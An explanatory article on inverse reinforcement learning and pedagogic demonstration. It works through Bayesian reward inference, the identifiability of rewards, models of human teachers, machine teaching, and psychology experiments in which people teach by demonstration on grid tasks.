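# Teaching and reward inference: how people deliberately show a robot what they want, and whether it should expect them to

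## Background: inferring what a person wants from what she does

Reward inference is the task of estimating what a person wants from what she does or says. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics study it because people find it hard to specify everything they care about in a task in a form a machine can use. A robot that could infer goals from behaviour would not need a complete specification. The best-known version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the learner observes someone acting, assumes that she pursues her goal reasonably well, and looks for the goal that would make her actions sensible.

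Often, though, the person knows that the robot is learning from her. She may then choose her actions partly to teach it, as a cook might wash her hands slowly and in full view of an apprentice. A demonstration (a sequence of human actions from which the learner infers the reward) is then close to a message. How much the robot should infer from it depends on whether she intended it as one.

### States, actions and rewards

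Most work in this field describes a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who makes one choice after another. It consists of:

- a set of states, the situations that can arise, such as the squares of a map on which a walker may stand;
- the actions open to her in each state;
- a transition function, which gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) once she has acted;
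- a reward function, which assigns a number to states or actions and so says what she wants;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how she got there.

A policy is a rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from there on. The action value, or Q-value, of an action is what she can expect if she takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

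Q(s, a) = expected [next reward + γ × best value of the next state]

Suppose the only reward is 10 points for reaching a gate, where the walk ends, and γ is 0.9. For a walker two steps from the gate, moving towards it has a Q-value of 9. Stepping away leaves her three steps from it and has a Q-value of about 7.3, which is lower because she reaches the gate later.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for a good policy.

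### From actions to beliefs

People make mistakes, so a learner that expected perfect choices would have to rule out a person's true goal after her first mistake. The usual remedy is to model her as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value.

P(a | s, r) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

Here r is the reward function the learner used to compute the Q-values, and ∝ means that the probabilities of all actions in a state still need scaling to add up to 1. The temperature τ sets the amount of noise. As τ approaches 0, the person always takes the best action, and as τ grows without limit, she chooses at random. If the walker near the gate has only her two moves to choose from, she steps towards the gate about 85% of the time at τ = 1 and about 58% of the time at τ = 5.

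This rule predicts actions from a reward. Bayes' rule turns it round. The learner starts with a belief, a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and after a demonstration d it updates that belief:

P(r | d) = P(d | r) P(r) / Σ P(d | r′) P(r′)

The sum runs over every candidate reward r′. Each reward is weighted in proportion to how probable the person's actions would be if she had that reward. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The probabilities of the world's responses cancel out because they do not depend on what she wants.

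*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) sets out the calculation in this form, with an equal prior probability on every candidate reward. Somebody must supply the formula with a list of candidate rewards and a model of how the person chooses, and both inputs cause problems.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Updating cannot separate two rewards that predict the same actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy and worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. In every state, the action the policy takes must have a Q-value at least as high as any other action's. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, including the one that assigns zero to everything, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

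Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices, in any environment, as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The two sets differ only in their units. But they also gave an example where the ambiguity matters. An agent on a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y, though less, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. The learner can't tell which from this grid, but it could from other environments. In one of Amin and Singh's, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

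One might hope that noise would help here, since the frequency of a person's mistakes carries information about how much she minds them. It does help, but not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. They assumed that the learner knows this noisy policy completely. Even so, the learner can assign any value it likes to each state and still find a reward function that produces the policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the recipe for a task with a fixed number of steps:

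r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × expected ν(s′)

The behaviour fixes only the first term, in which π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action. The function ν is arbitrary and may differ from one time step to the next. The reward adds ν for the state the agent leaves and subtracts it for the state the agent enters, and over a whole walk these terms cancel in a way that doesn't affect the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues showed that the learner can resolve this ambiguity by observing the same agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

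Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the robot is for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert under her own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. That is good enough for a robot that repeats a task in the place where it saw the task done, but not for one that has to serve the person somewhere new, where two rewards that fit the same behavior in the old setting may lead to different behavior.

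All of these results take the person's behaviour as given and rely on observing more of it, from more places. But if she wants the robot to understand her, and several paths serve her equally well, she can take the one that makes clear what she wants.

### When the person knows that a robot is learning from her

The learner's other input is a model of how the person chooses, which determines whether the learner can make use of such teaching. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three standard models: perfectly optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice, and the variety that rewards randomness. All three describe someone doing the task rather than teaching it. None is quite true of people, who, for instance, discount the future differently than these models assume and often dislike risk. A mismatch between the learner's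 model of the human and how the human behaves is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will ever be free of it, so they study how large an error in the inferred reward a given error in the model can cause.

Teaching is an unusual case of misspecification because the person departs from the model by being helpful. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a watching robot to make coffee. A sensible person would also show it where the spare beans are and what to do about a pot left on the hotplate, neither of which makes the coffee any sooner. The paper calls the standard assumption "demonstration by expert" and concludes that designers should expect experienced users to break it. It shows mathematically that breaking the assumption can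 give better results, which is a reason to suspect that people will do so, but the argument does not rest on observations of people.

Psychology provides some general support. In *Cognitive Science as a Source of Forward and Inverse Models*, a review for engineers, Ho and Griffiths (2021) stress that people adapt to a system according to their best guess about how it works. An engineer therefore has to predict both the person's behavior and what the person expects of the machine.

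The standard assumption can still hold in some settings. A car that learns from recordings of ordinary motorists is learning from people who aren't trying to teach it, and Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, accept the assumption for that case. They focus on collaboration, where the person knows that the robot needs to learn, and they distinguish two kinds of human and two kinds of learner.

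A **literal human** acts to obtain the reward and ignores what the learner will infer from her actions. A **pedagogic human** chooses actions partly or wholly to teach the learner about the reward. A **literal learner** interprets behaviour as if the human were literal, as standard IRL does. A **pragmatic learner** interprets behaviour as if the human were pedagogic.

The names vary between authors, most of all for the pragmatic learner. Milli and Dragan call it the "pedagogic robot", which is easy to misread because the robot is not teaching anybody. "Pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where it refers to what a listener gathers from a speaker's choice of words beyond their literal meaning. Ho and colleagues describe the two kinds of human as "doing" and "showing".

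This reasoning can continue to higher levels. A human could choose her actions with a pragmatic learner in mind, a learner could allow for that, and so on.

### A path across grass

A small example, adapted from the first figure in Milli and Dragan, illustrates the difference. A robot watches a person walk to a destination. She can cross a lawn or keep to the pavement, and the two routes are equally good unless walking on grass is forbidden. The robot knows that walking on pavement is always allowed, and its prior probability that walking on grass is allowed is ½.

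If grass is allowed, the literal human has no reason to prefer either route and takes each with probability ½. If grass is not allowed, she always takes the pavement.

| | She takes the grass | She takes the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Grass is allowed | ½ | ½ |
| Grass is not allowed | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that a literal learner sees her on the grass. Only one of the two hypotheses permits that, and Bayes' rule gives

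P(allowed | grass) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Now suppose that it sees her on the pavement. Both hypotheses permit this, but "not allowed" predicted it twice as strongly:

P(allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + 1 × ½) = ¼ / ¾ = ⅓.

So seeing her cross the grass settles the matter, while seeing her take the pavement only lowers the robot's belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. If she chooses independently each time, every walk on the pavement halves the odds that grass is allowed, and the belief falls to 1/5 after two walks and 1/9 after three. A literal learner never becomes certain that the lawn is off limits, because she may be free to cross the grass and happen not to.

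The learner's certainty after seeing her step on grass comes from the assumption that she never errs. If she has a Boltzmann temperature of 1 and loses 2 points for stepping on forbidden grass, she will still step on it about 12% of the time. A literal learner that allows for this puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0.81 after seeing her on grass, instead of 1, and at 0.36 after seeing her on pavement. The example leaves out this noise to keep the fractions simple.

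A pedagogic human differs from the literal one in only one row of the table. If grass is allowed, she always walks on it, because walking on the pavement would leave the robot unsure whether grass is allowed.

### How the two lines of research met

IRL goes back to a conference paper by Stuart Russell, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), which noted that behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. Two years later, Ng and Russell published the first algorithms, which choose, among the many rewards that fit the observed policy, the one that separates it most sharply from other policies. Bayesian and noisy versions followed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Ramachandran and Amir, in 2007, with placing an explicit prior on rewards, and Ziebart and colleagues, in 2008, with a version that starts from a uniform prior over paths. All of this work treated the human as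 a source of data.

Since the early 1990s, research on optimal teaching had studied how to choose the examples that best train a given learner, but for a long time those examples had little to do with rewards or robots. Cakmak and Lopes applied optimal teaching to IRL in 2012. Their teacher picks the starting points that will leave the learner least uncertain, and an expert then follows the best path from each one, without altering it to make it more informative.

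Psychologists had built models of both goal inference and teaching. Ho and Griffiths describe studies in which adults, children and infants work out other people's goals by assuming that those people act roughly rationally, much as an IRL algorithm does. They also describe Bayesian pedagogy, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths set out at length in 2014. In this model, a teacher chooses examples by considering what the learner will infer from them, and the learner interprets the examples knowing that the teacher chose them this way.

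Two papers at NeurIPS 2016, a large machine learning conference, combined these lines of work. Ho and colleagues applied the pedagogy model to whole demonstrations, so that a path through a grid could serve as a teacher's example, and compared the result with the paths that people took. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who came from robotics, modeled a game in which the human and the robot both earn the human's reward but only she knows what it is. Teaching emerged in the solution even though they had not made it one of the human's aims.

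## How a teacher chooses what to show

A pedagogic human, unlike a literal one, has to work out which of her possible actions would teach the learner most, and how much effort that is worth. Ho and colleagues proposed in 2016 that she picks a complete demonstration from a list. They later replaced this account with one in which she plans step by step and keeps track of what the learner believes. They offer both accounts as descriptions of how people teach. Computer scientists who study optimal teaching instead look for the fewest examples needed to teach the learner.

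### Picking a whole demonstration

The 2016 model adapts Bayesian pedagogy, which Ho and colleagues introduce with an example that uses numbers instead of actions. A teacher wants to convey the concept "even numbers" with three examples. If she drew them at random from a finite stock of even numbers, putting each one back, she would be just as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

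Suppose the stock is the 500 even numbers up to 1,000, and the learner considers only two concepts, "the number 2" and "even numbers", which are equally likely at first. The draw 2, 2, 2 is certain if the concept is "the number 2", but has a probability of only 1 in 500³ if it is "even numbers". After that draw, the learner's belief in "even numbers" drops to about 1 in 125 million. After 2, 18, 202, which are also true examples of "even numbers", that belief is 1, because 18 and 202 rule out "the number 2".

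The same rule works for demonstrations. The teacher chooses a demonstration d with a probability that depends on how strongly a literal learner would believe in the true reward r after seeing it:

P_teacher(d | r) = P_learner(r | d)^α / Σ P_learner(r | d′)^α

The sum runs over every demonstration on her list. The algorithm has five steps.

1. For each candidate reward, compute the Q-values and turn them into a Boltzmann policy. This is how a literal human with that reward would act.
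2. List the demonstrations to consider. Each must begin in a permitted starting state, stay within a maximum length, and have more than a minimum probability under at least one of the policies.
3. Build a table with a row for each reward and a column for each demonstration, and enter the probability that a literal human with that reward would produce that demonstration.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to each column, with equal priors. The table now holds the literal learner's beliefs.
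5. Take the row for the true reward, raise every entry to the power α, and rescale the row so that it adds up to 1.

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors demonstrations that teach well. At α = 0 every entry becomes 1, and she picks from the list at random. At α = 1 she chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to the belief in the truth it would give the learner, which psychologists call probability matching. In the limit of large α, she always chooses the demonstration that leaves the learner most confident of the truth.

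### The teacher on the grass

In the grass example, the literal learner's belief that grass is allowed is 1 after a crossing and ⅓ after a walk on the pavement, and the teacher needs only those two numbers. If grass is allowed and α = 1,

P(she takes the grass | allowed) = 1 / (1 + ⅓) = ¾.

The literal human crosses with probability ½. After watching this teacher once, a literal learner assigns the truth a probability of 5/6 on average, compared with 2/3 after watching the literal human once. At α = 2, the teacher crosses with probability 9/10. As α grows, the teacher approaches the pedagogic human of the previous section, who always crosses when she is allowed to.

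If grass is forbidden, crossing it would make the learner assign zero probability to the truth, so for any α above 0 the teacher keeps to the pavement. This result depends on the assumption that people never err, and the model works less well when it allows for errors. The table gives the probability that the teacher takes the grass in the version with errors, where a step on forbidden grass loses her 2 points and the temperature is 1.

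| Who is walking | Allowed, no errors | Allowed, with errors | Forbidden, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Teacher, α = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Teacher, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Teacher, α = 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Teacher, α = 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | under 0.01 |

With α = 1, the teacher steps on forbidden grass about twice as often as someone who isn't teaching, because the formula includes no direct penalty for doing so. Her own reward affects her choice only through what a learner would infer from her actions, and a learner that allows for errors still assigns some probability to the grass being forbidden after seeing her step on it. A high α makes the problem less visible but doesn't remove it, since a teacher who cares only about the learner's conclusion will also give up any amount of her own reward for a slightly clearer demonstration.

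### Why routes bend and loop

Even so, the model explains some behaviour that looks odd in somebody who is merely doing a task, such as taking a particular route when several are equally short. Ho and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid three squares wide and two deep. The walker starts in the middle of one long side, and her goal is X or Y, the two corners on the other long side. She can reach X in two steps by going sideways and then forwards, or forwards and then sideways.

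Going forwards first is just as good a start for someone who wants Y. That person could end up at X by this inner route with one mistake, at the last step, but would need two mistakes to get there by the outer route. A learner that allows for mistakes is therefore surer that the teacher wants X after seeing the outer route. If a literal human takes a wrong step one time in ten, otherwise splits evenly between equally good steps, and can't turn back, the learner's belief in X is 0.98 after the outer route and 0.90 after the inner one. At α = 1 the teacher only slightly prefers the outer route, taking it 49% of the time and the inner route 45% (she walks to the wrong corner the other 6%). At α = 10 the split is about 69% to 31%.

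A teacher takes detours when the learner has to find out about kinds of ground as well as a destination. Ho and colleagues use a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles are always worth 0, and a yellow tile ends the walk and earns 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan are each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight candidate rewards. A literal human takes the shortest safe route and may never touch a coloured tile. In the model, the teacher walks through every safe colour, and stays on a safe coloured tile when a white one would serve her equally well, because the learner already knows about white. If she visits orange and cyan but walks round purple, the learner has good reason to think that purple is dangerous.

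The teacher walks in loops because each repeated crossing strengthens the evidence. In the grass example with errors, each crossing multiplies the odds that grass is allowed by about 4.2, so the learner's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.81, then 0.95, then 0.99. To cross again, the teacher has to go back, which makes no sense for someone simply trying to get somewhere. But going back is about equally unlikely under every candidate reward, so the return steps nearly cancel in Bayes' rule and barely change the learner's belief. The model produces loops whenever the penalty for extra steps is small and the return steps don't lead the learner to believe anything false.

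### Planning over the learner's belief

Nothing in the trajectory model, apart from the limit on length, tells the teacher when to stop. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, rebuilt it so that teaching has a price. Their teacher still earns her ordinary reward. She also earns a bonus, positive or negative, each time the learner's belief in the true reward changes:

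r′ = r + κ × (belief in the true reward after the step − belief before it)

To plan with this reward, she needs a state that includes both her position in the world and the learner's belief. Each action changes her position according to the usual transition function and updates the learner's belief by Bayes' rule. She then plans as usual, computing Q-values for these combined states and choosing actions with Boltzmann probabilities.

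The weight κ sets how many task points a gain in the learner's belief in the truth is worth to the teacher. At κ = 0 she is a literal human. At κ = 10, raising that belief from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 4 points to her. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) call the same weight β and set it to 10 when they simulate a teacher on the coloured grid. Their learner starts with a belief of 1/8 in each reward, so making it certain of the true one earns the teacher 8.75 points before discounting. That is nearly as much as she gets for reaching the goal, and more than she would lose by stepping on four dangerous tiles.

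In the error-free grass example, when grass is allowed, crossing it raises the learner's belief in the truth from ½ to 1 and earns the teacher κ/2. Taking the pavement lowers that belief from ½ to ⅓ and loses her κ/6. The difference is ⅔κ, so a teacher who plans without noise will cross the grass as long as the mud takes away less than that, which is 2 points when κ = 3. The trajectory model's fault on forbidden grass also disappears, because the teacher now loses 2 points for stepping on the lawn and more for misleading the learner. With κ = 3, and with errors, she steps on it about 3% of the time, compared with 12% for the literal human.

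Since the bonus pays for changes in belief, most of it cancels over a whole walk. Write b₀ for the learner's initial belief in the true reward and b_T for its final one. Without discounting,

κ(b₁ − b₀) + κ(b₂ − b₁) + … + κ(b_T − b_{T−1}) = κ(b_T − b₀).

The learner's beliefs between the start and the end don't affect the teacher's total bonus. A misleading step does not reduce the bonus if a later step corrects it, and a detour is worthwhile only if it leaves the learner better informed at the end, by enough to outweigh the extra effort. So the teacher eventually stops looping. With κ = 10, the first three crossings of the lawn are worth about 3.1, 1.4 and 0.4 points. If each extra crossing loses her 1 point for effort, she goes back once and then continues her walk. Rewarding the level of the learner's belief at every step would have been a mistake, because she could then earn more by never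 arriving.

The published versions discount future gains, so the teacher also prefers to inform the learner early. Ho and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 for their simulated teacher in 2018, which means a rise in belief ten steps from now counts 35% as much as the same rise now.

Planning over beliefs also avoids the need to list every complete demonstration, a list that grows to 262,144 sequences for nine steps with four moves available at each. It also works when actions sometimes fail and the teacher can't be sure of completing a particular sequence. Because the learner's belief is part of the state, the teacher can act differently on her first and second visits to a tile, which a policy defined on tiles alone cannot represent. The computation is harder, though, because beliefs vary continuously. Ho and colleagues first restrict them to a finite set that a walker is likely to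 produce, then solve the simplified problem exactly.

Reversing the sign of the bonus makes the same planner hide its goal, a possibility that Ho and colleagues note but do not pursue. Planning problems of this kind are called *observer-aware*. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) builds on a 2021 framework by Miura and Zilberstein, in which an agent's reward can be any function of its state, its action and an observer's beliefs about it. Miura and Zilberstein used the framework, for example, to formalise legibility, which means moving so that an observer can easily tell where the agent is heading.

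### Teaching with as few examples as possible

In optimal teaching, also known as machine teaching, the teacher chooses what to show so that the learner learns as efficiently as possible. Researchers study it to find out how good a teacher could be, and none of them claim that people teach this way.

The basic measure comes from Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. They consider concepts, each of which sorts every possible example into "yes" or "no". A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of correctly labelled examples that contradicts every other concept the learner is considering. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts C is the length of the shortest such list for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

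TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses the task of learning a cut-off point on a line to show how a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. A learner that receives random examples has an error of roughly 1/n after n of them, so it needs about a thousand to get the error down to one part in a thousand. A learner that picks its own questions can halve the error each time, so it needs about ten. A teacher needs only two examples, one just on each side of the cut-off.

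Some classes take many examples to teach, though. A park might have 100 lawns, at most one of which is forbidden. If one is forbidden, the teacher only has to point to it. If none is, she has to show all 100, because each permitted lawn rules out only itself as the forbidden one. The teaching dimension is therefore 100. Goldman and Kearns use a class with this structure to show how large the teaching dimension can get, and they prove that removing the concept "none is forbidden" reduces it to 1.

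A learner that expected the teacher to help could do much better. When shown a permitted lawn, it could infer that no lawn is forbidden, because the teacher would have shown it a forbidden one if there were one. This kind of inference separates a pragmatic learner from a literal one, but Goldman and Kearns deliberately exclude it. They are measuring how hard a concept is to teach, so they sensibly require the examples to work on any learner that discards contradicted concepts, whatever its algorithm. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree on a code beforehand, and the measure would mean nothing.

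Finding the shortest teaching sequence is a set-cover problem. Each example eliminates some set of rival concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all the rivals. Set cover is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. But a teacher who keeps choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals gets a sequence within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

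Demonstrations are worse examples than these because they have no labels. The teacher can't show the learner a forbidden step marked "no". A walk on the pavement fits both hypotheses about the grass, so a learner that only discards contradicted hypotheses can watch a hundred such walks without ruling out either one.

She can, however, choose where to start. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, built their teacher around this choice. Their learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as types of ground, and it has to find the weights w. If the expert takes action a where she could have taken b, the learner concludes that a was at least as good:

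w · (μ_a − μ_b) ≥ 0

Here μ_a lists how much of each feature she can expect to encounter, with later encounters discounted, if she takes action a and then acts optimally. Each inequality rules out the possible weights on one side of a flat plane. The algorithm estimates how much space remains by drawing weights at random and counting those that satisfy every inequality so far. It then adds the demonstration that shrinks the space most, and repeats. Cakmak and Lopes argue that when the expert has a single best action everywhere, choosing demonstrations one at a time this way achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction.

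On a map where dark ground carries a higher penalty than light ground, the algorithm starts the expert where a long route over light ground is only just better than a short one over dark ground. Her choice there pins down the ratio of the two penalties, so one demonstration is enough. When Cakmak and Lopes chose the starting points at random, the learner needed on average 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well on two of the tasks, and 8 times as many on the other two. In the grass example, the equivalent is to start her where the lawn is a short cut. If she walks round it anyway, even a learner that can only discard contradicted hypotheses can tell that grass is forbidden.

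*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns the problem back into set cover. Its algorithm finds the inequalities that define the set of rewards for which the expert's policy is optimal, then looks for the fewest demonstrations that together imply them all, rather than estimating a volume. No set of optimal demonstrations in the same environment can narrow the rewards further, so even the best teacher cannot remove the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described with such demonstrations alone.

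The expert loses nothing along the way by teaching like this, because she keeps to her best path, whereas Ho and colleagues' teacher will take a worse path if it is informative enough. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, also don't restrict the teacher to the best path, and let her switch between policies to teach different parts of an environment. In the belief-planning model, raising κ makes a person more willing to take a worse path to inform the learner. When κ is very large, the task hardly matters to her, and she does whatever will inform the learner most.

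### What the teacher has to know about the learner

Each of these teachers relies on a model of the learner. Goldman and Kearns's teacher needs to know the least, only which concepts the learner is considering and that it discards those an example contradicts. Cakmak and Lopes's teacher must also know the learner's features and discount factor. The teacher in Ho and colleagues' models needs to know the full list of candidate rewards, the learner's prior, how much error the learner expects from people, and that it updates by Bayes' rule as a literal learner would. In the belief-planning model, the teacher therefore always knows exactly what the learner believes. Ho and colleagues concede that real teachers rarely know this, and that uncertainty about the learner's belief might change what a person chooses to show.

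Some errors only waste effort. Suppose the robot already thinks grass is allowed with probability 0.9, but the teacher believes it puts the probability at ½. With κ = 3, she would give up as many as 2 points to walk on the grass, for a gain actually worth about half a point to her.

A teacher who is wrong about how the learner reasons will choose different demonstrations. Ho and colleagues simulated this on a grid with "jumper" tiles, which carry a walker over the next square 3/4 of the time if they are strong and 1/4 of the time if they are weak. Landing on a red square costs 10 points. Trying to jump over one therefore loses 2.5 points on average from a strong tile and 7.5 from a weak one, so a sensible person who tries it presumably knows that the tile is strong. Even a failed attempt is informative, but only to a learner that considers why the teacher jumped. Ho and colleagues compared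 a teacher who plans for such a learner with one who plans for a learner that only counts how often jumps succeed. Both jumped more than somebody just doing the task, but only the teacher who expected the learner to interpret her intentions took more of the risky jumps.

The list of candidate rewards matters most, because with the wrong list, good teaching can mislead the learner. Looping over a safe tile works on the coloured grid because the learner knows that a coloured tile is worth either 0 or −2. The robot on the lawn could be given a third hypothesis, that the person *likes* grass and earns 2 points for each crossing, with all three equally likely at the start. If grass is in fact merely allowed, one crossing leaves the robot's belief in the correct hypothesis at ⅓. After three crossings, that belief has fallen to 15%, and the robot is 84% sure that she enjoys walking on grass. When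 Ho and colleagues fed their teaching demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, they barred it from giving a positive value to any tile except the goal, which prevented this error.

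## What people do when they teach by demonstration

The models in the previous section predict that a teacher will take clearer routes than someone who is just doing the task, touch more kinds of ground, and sometimes go back over it. Psychologists have tested these predictions by giving two groups the same task and telling only one of them that somebody will learn from watching. There is good evidence that people change their behaviour when they teach, at least when an experimenter asks them to teach in a small computer game. The evidence is more mixed on whether they change it in the way the models predict and whether the changes help the learner much. There is little evidence of any kind about people teaching robots.

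### Three goals on a grid

For the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 59. Everyone moved around a grid with three possible goals, marked %, & and #. They first practised finding the rewarded goal by themselves. Then one group read on the screen where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group read an instruction to show a partner where the reward was. The partner would see their moves but didn't know the goal, and each person's bonus depended on how well their partner did at the task.

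The partner could look at where the walk ended, so people hardly needed to take a clearer route. The experiment tests whether they take one anyway. To reach &, for example, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right. The model gives a higher probability to going up first, because more of the moves on the right-first route would also suit someone heading for #.

Ho and colleagues counted how often people took the clearer route to & or %, with a stated maximum of three for each goal. The teachers averaged 1.82 and the other group 1.05, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The stated maximum may be wrong for &, which appears only twice in the paper's list of eight trials. That would explain why people scored lower on & (1.15) than on % (1.73), as both scores are about 58% of the listed trials. Such an error wouldn't affect the comparison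 between the groups, since both had the same trials. With either maximum, the teachers didn't use the clearer route in more than a quarter of trials where they could have.

The model predicts no difference between the groups when the goal is #, but teachers more often took a "swerving" path to it, with more than one change of direction. They did so on 0.83 trials on average, compared with 0.26 for the other group. Ho and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at plots of the routes, so it needs its own experiment. They suggest that people swerve to signal that they are heading directly for the goal. That would make sense on a grid without diagonal moves, where a staircase is the closest thing to a straight line. If they are right, people have an idea of what purposeful movement looks like that the model doesn't include.

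### Showing which tiles are safe

The second experiment used the grid of coloured tiles from the previous section, where orange, purple and cyan tiles can each be safe or dangerous. Ho and colleagues again recruited 60 people and analysed data from 58. Each person first practised with all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, learning a combination on one grid and then applying it to another without feedback. Both groups were then shown on screen which colours were safe, and earned points for their own walk.

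The teachers also read that a partner would watch them, then apply the lesson to a different grid, and that they would receive the partner's points as well as their own. The grids had to differ because, if they were the same, the best way to teach would be to do the task well and let the partner copy it.

| | Only doing the task | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| How widely visits spread over the three colours (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
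| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to squares already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is zero when a person visits only one colour and rises as visits spread more evenly over several. All three differences are statistically significant and in the direction the model predicts. The first two are modest, but the third is striking because people who are only doing the task almost never go back. It also matches the loops in the model's own demonstrations.

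The two groups earned about the same number of points on their walks. Teaching did not lower a person's score, since extra steps carried no penalty and a safe coloured tile was worth as much as a white one. The experiment shows that people will make an extra effort to teach when it takes them only a little time, but it cannot show how much reward they would give up to do so.

### Is it teaching or wandering?

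Somebody who wandered at random would also visit more colours and return to more squares, so Ho and colleagues fitted two models to the routes to rule this out. One was an ordinary Boltzmann planner with an adjustable amount of noise, and the other was the model of a teacher who picks whole demonstrations. The planner better fitted the people who were only doing the task, and the teaching model better fitted the teachers, even though the planner could have imitated wandering with more noise. The teaching model has four adjustable settings and the planner only one, but if that flexibility alone explained its better fit to the teachers, it should have fitted the other group better too.

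The model's fitted parameters are less reassuring. Ho and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of the eight combinations of safe colours. For the teachers, the exponent α, which sets how strongly a teacher favours informative demonstrations, was 1 for five of the combinations and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. The same people taught all eight, and it is hard to see why they would favour informative demonstrations twenty times as strongly when purple is dangerous as when every colour is safe. Either the data don't determine α precisely, or the model captures the general pattern of people's teaching without measuring anything stable about them.

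*Communication in Action*, the later paper by Ho and colleagues, fits the belief-planning model to each person separately. Its first experiment on demonstrators appears to be a second analysis of the 2016 paper's data rather than a replication, since the task, the number of recruits (60) and the number of exclusions (two) are the same in both papers.

The belief-planning model includes the ordinary planner as a special case and adds three parameters, so it always fits at least as well. The usual measure of the improvement is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which three useless parameters would raise by about 3 per person by chance. This measure averaged 13.5 for the teachers but only 3.5 for the people who were just doing the task, so the learner's beliefs explained almost nothing about the second group's routes. Ho and colleagues randomly reassigned people to the two groups 10,000 times,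 and no reassignment produced as large a difference.

This is good evidence that the teachers weren't moving at random, but not that they worked out a learner's beliefs by Bayes' rule. A person who followed a simple rule, such as "touch every safe colour and go over it again", would take many of the same routes, and neither paper tests that rule as an alternative explanation on the coloured grid. Ho and colleagues offer the model as a description of the problem a teacher solves, and leave open how she solves it.

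### Taking risks to make a point

The second demonstrator experiment in *Communication in Action* does include a rival account of teaching. It uses the grid from the previous section, where strong or weak "jumper" tiles can carry a walker over a red square. Eighty people took part, 41 of them as teachers. Reaching the goal earned 50 points and each step lost 1. Everyone first practised on 16 grids where they had to find out whether the jumpers were strong. They then played eight grids twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones, and the experimenters told them which kind they had. Each teacher's partner watched and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and the teacher won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

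The teachers made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the other group. Their jumps were also more often risky, with about 2.7 times the odds of landing on a red square in play. Both of Ho and colleagues' simulated teachers jump more, but only the one that expects the learner to interpret its intentions also takes risky jumps more often. So when people teach, they seem to consider how a watcher will interpret their intentions, which no rule about visiting many tiles would capture.

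Unlike on the coloured grid, teaching here meant losing points, though few compared with what the teacher could gain. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more to the teacher than a wrong one. Jumping at a red square from a strong tile loses 2.5 points on average, so the teacher breaks even if the jump makes a right answer 2.5 percentage points more likely. The experiment shows that people will accept a loss in the task to inform someone when they stand to gain far more from doing so. This may not apply to a person who would have to scratch her car to teach it something.

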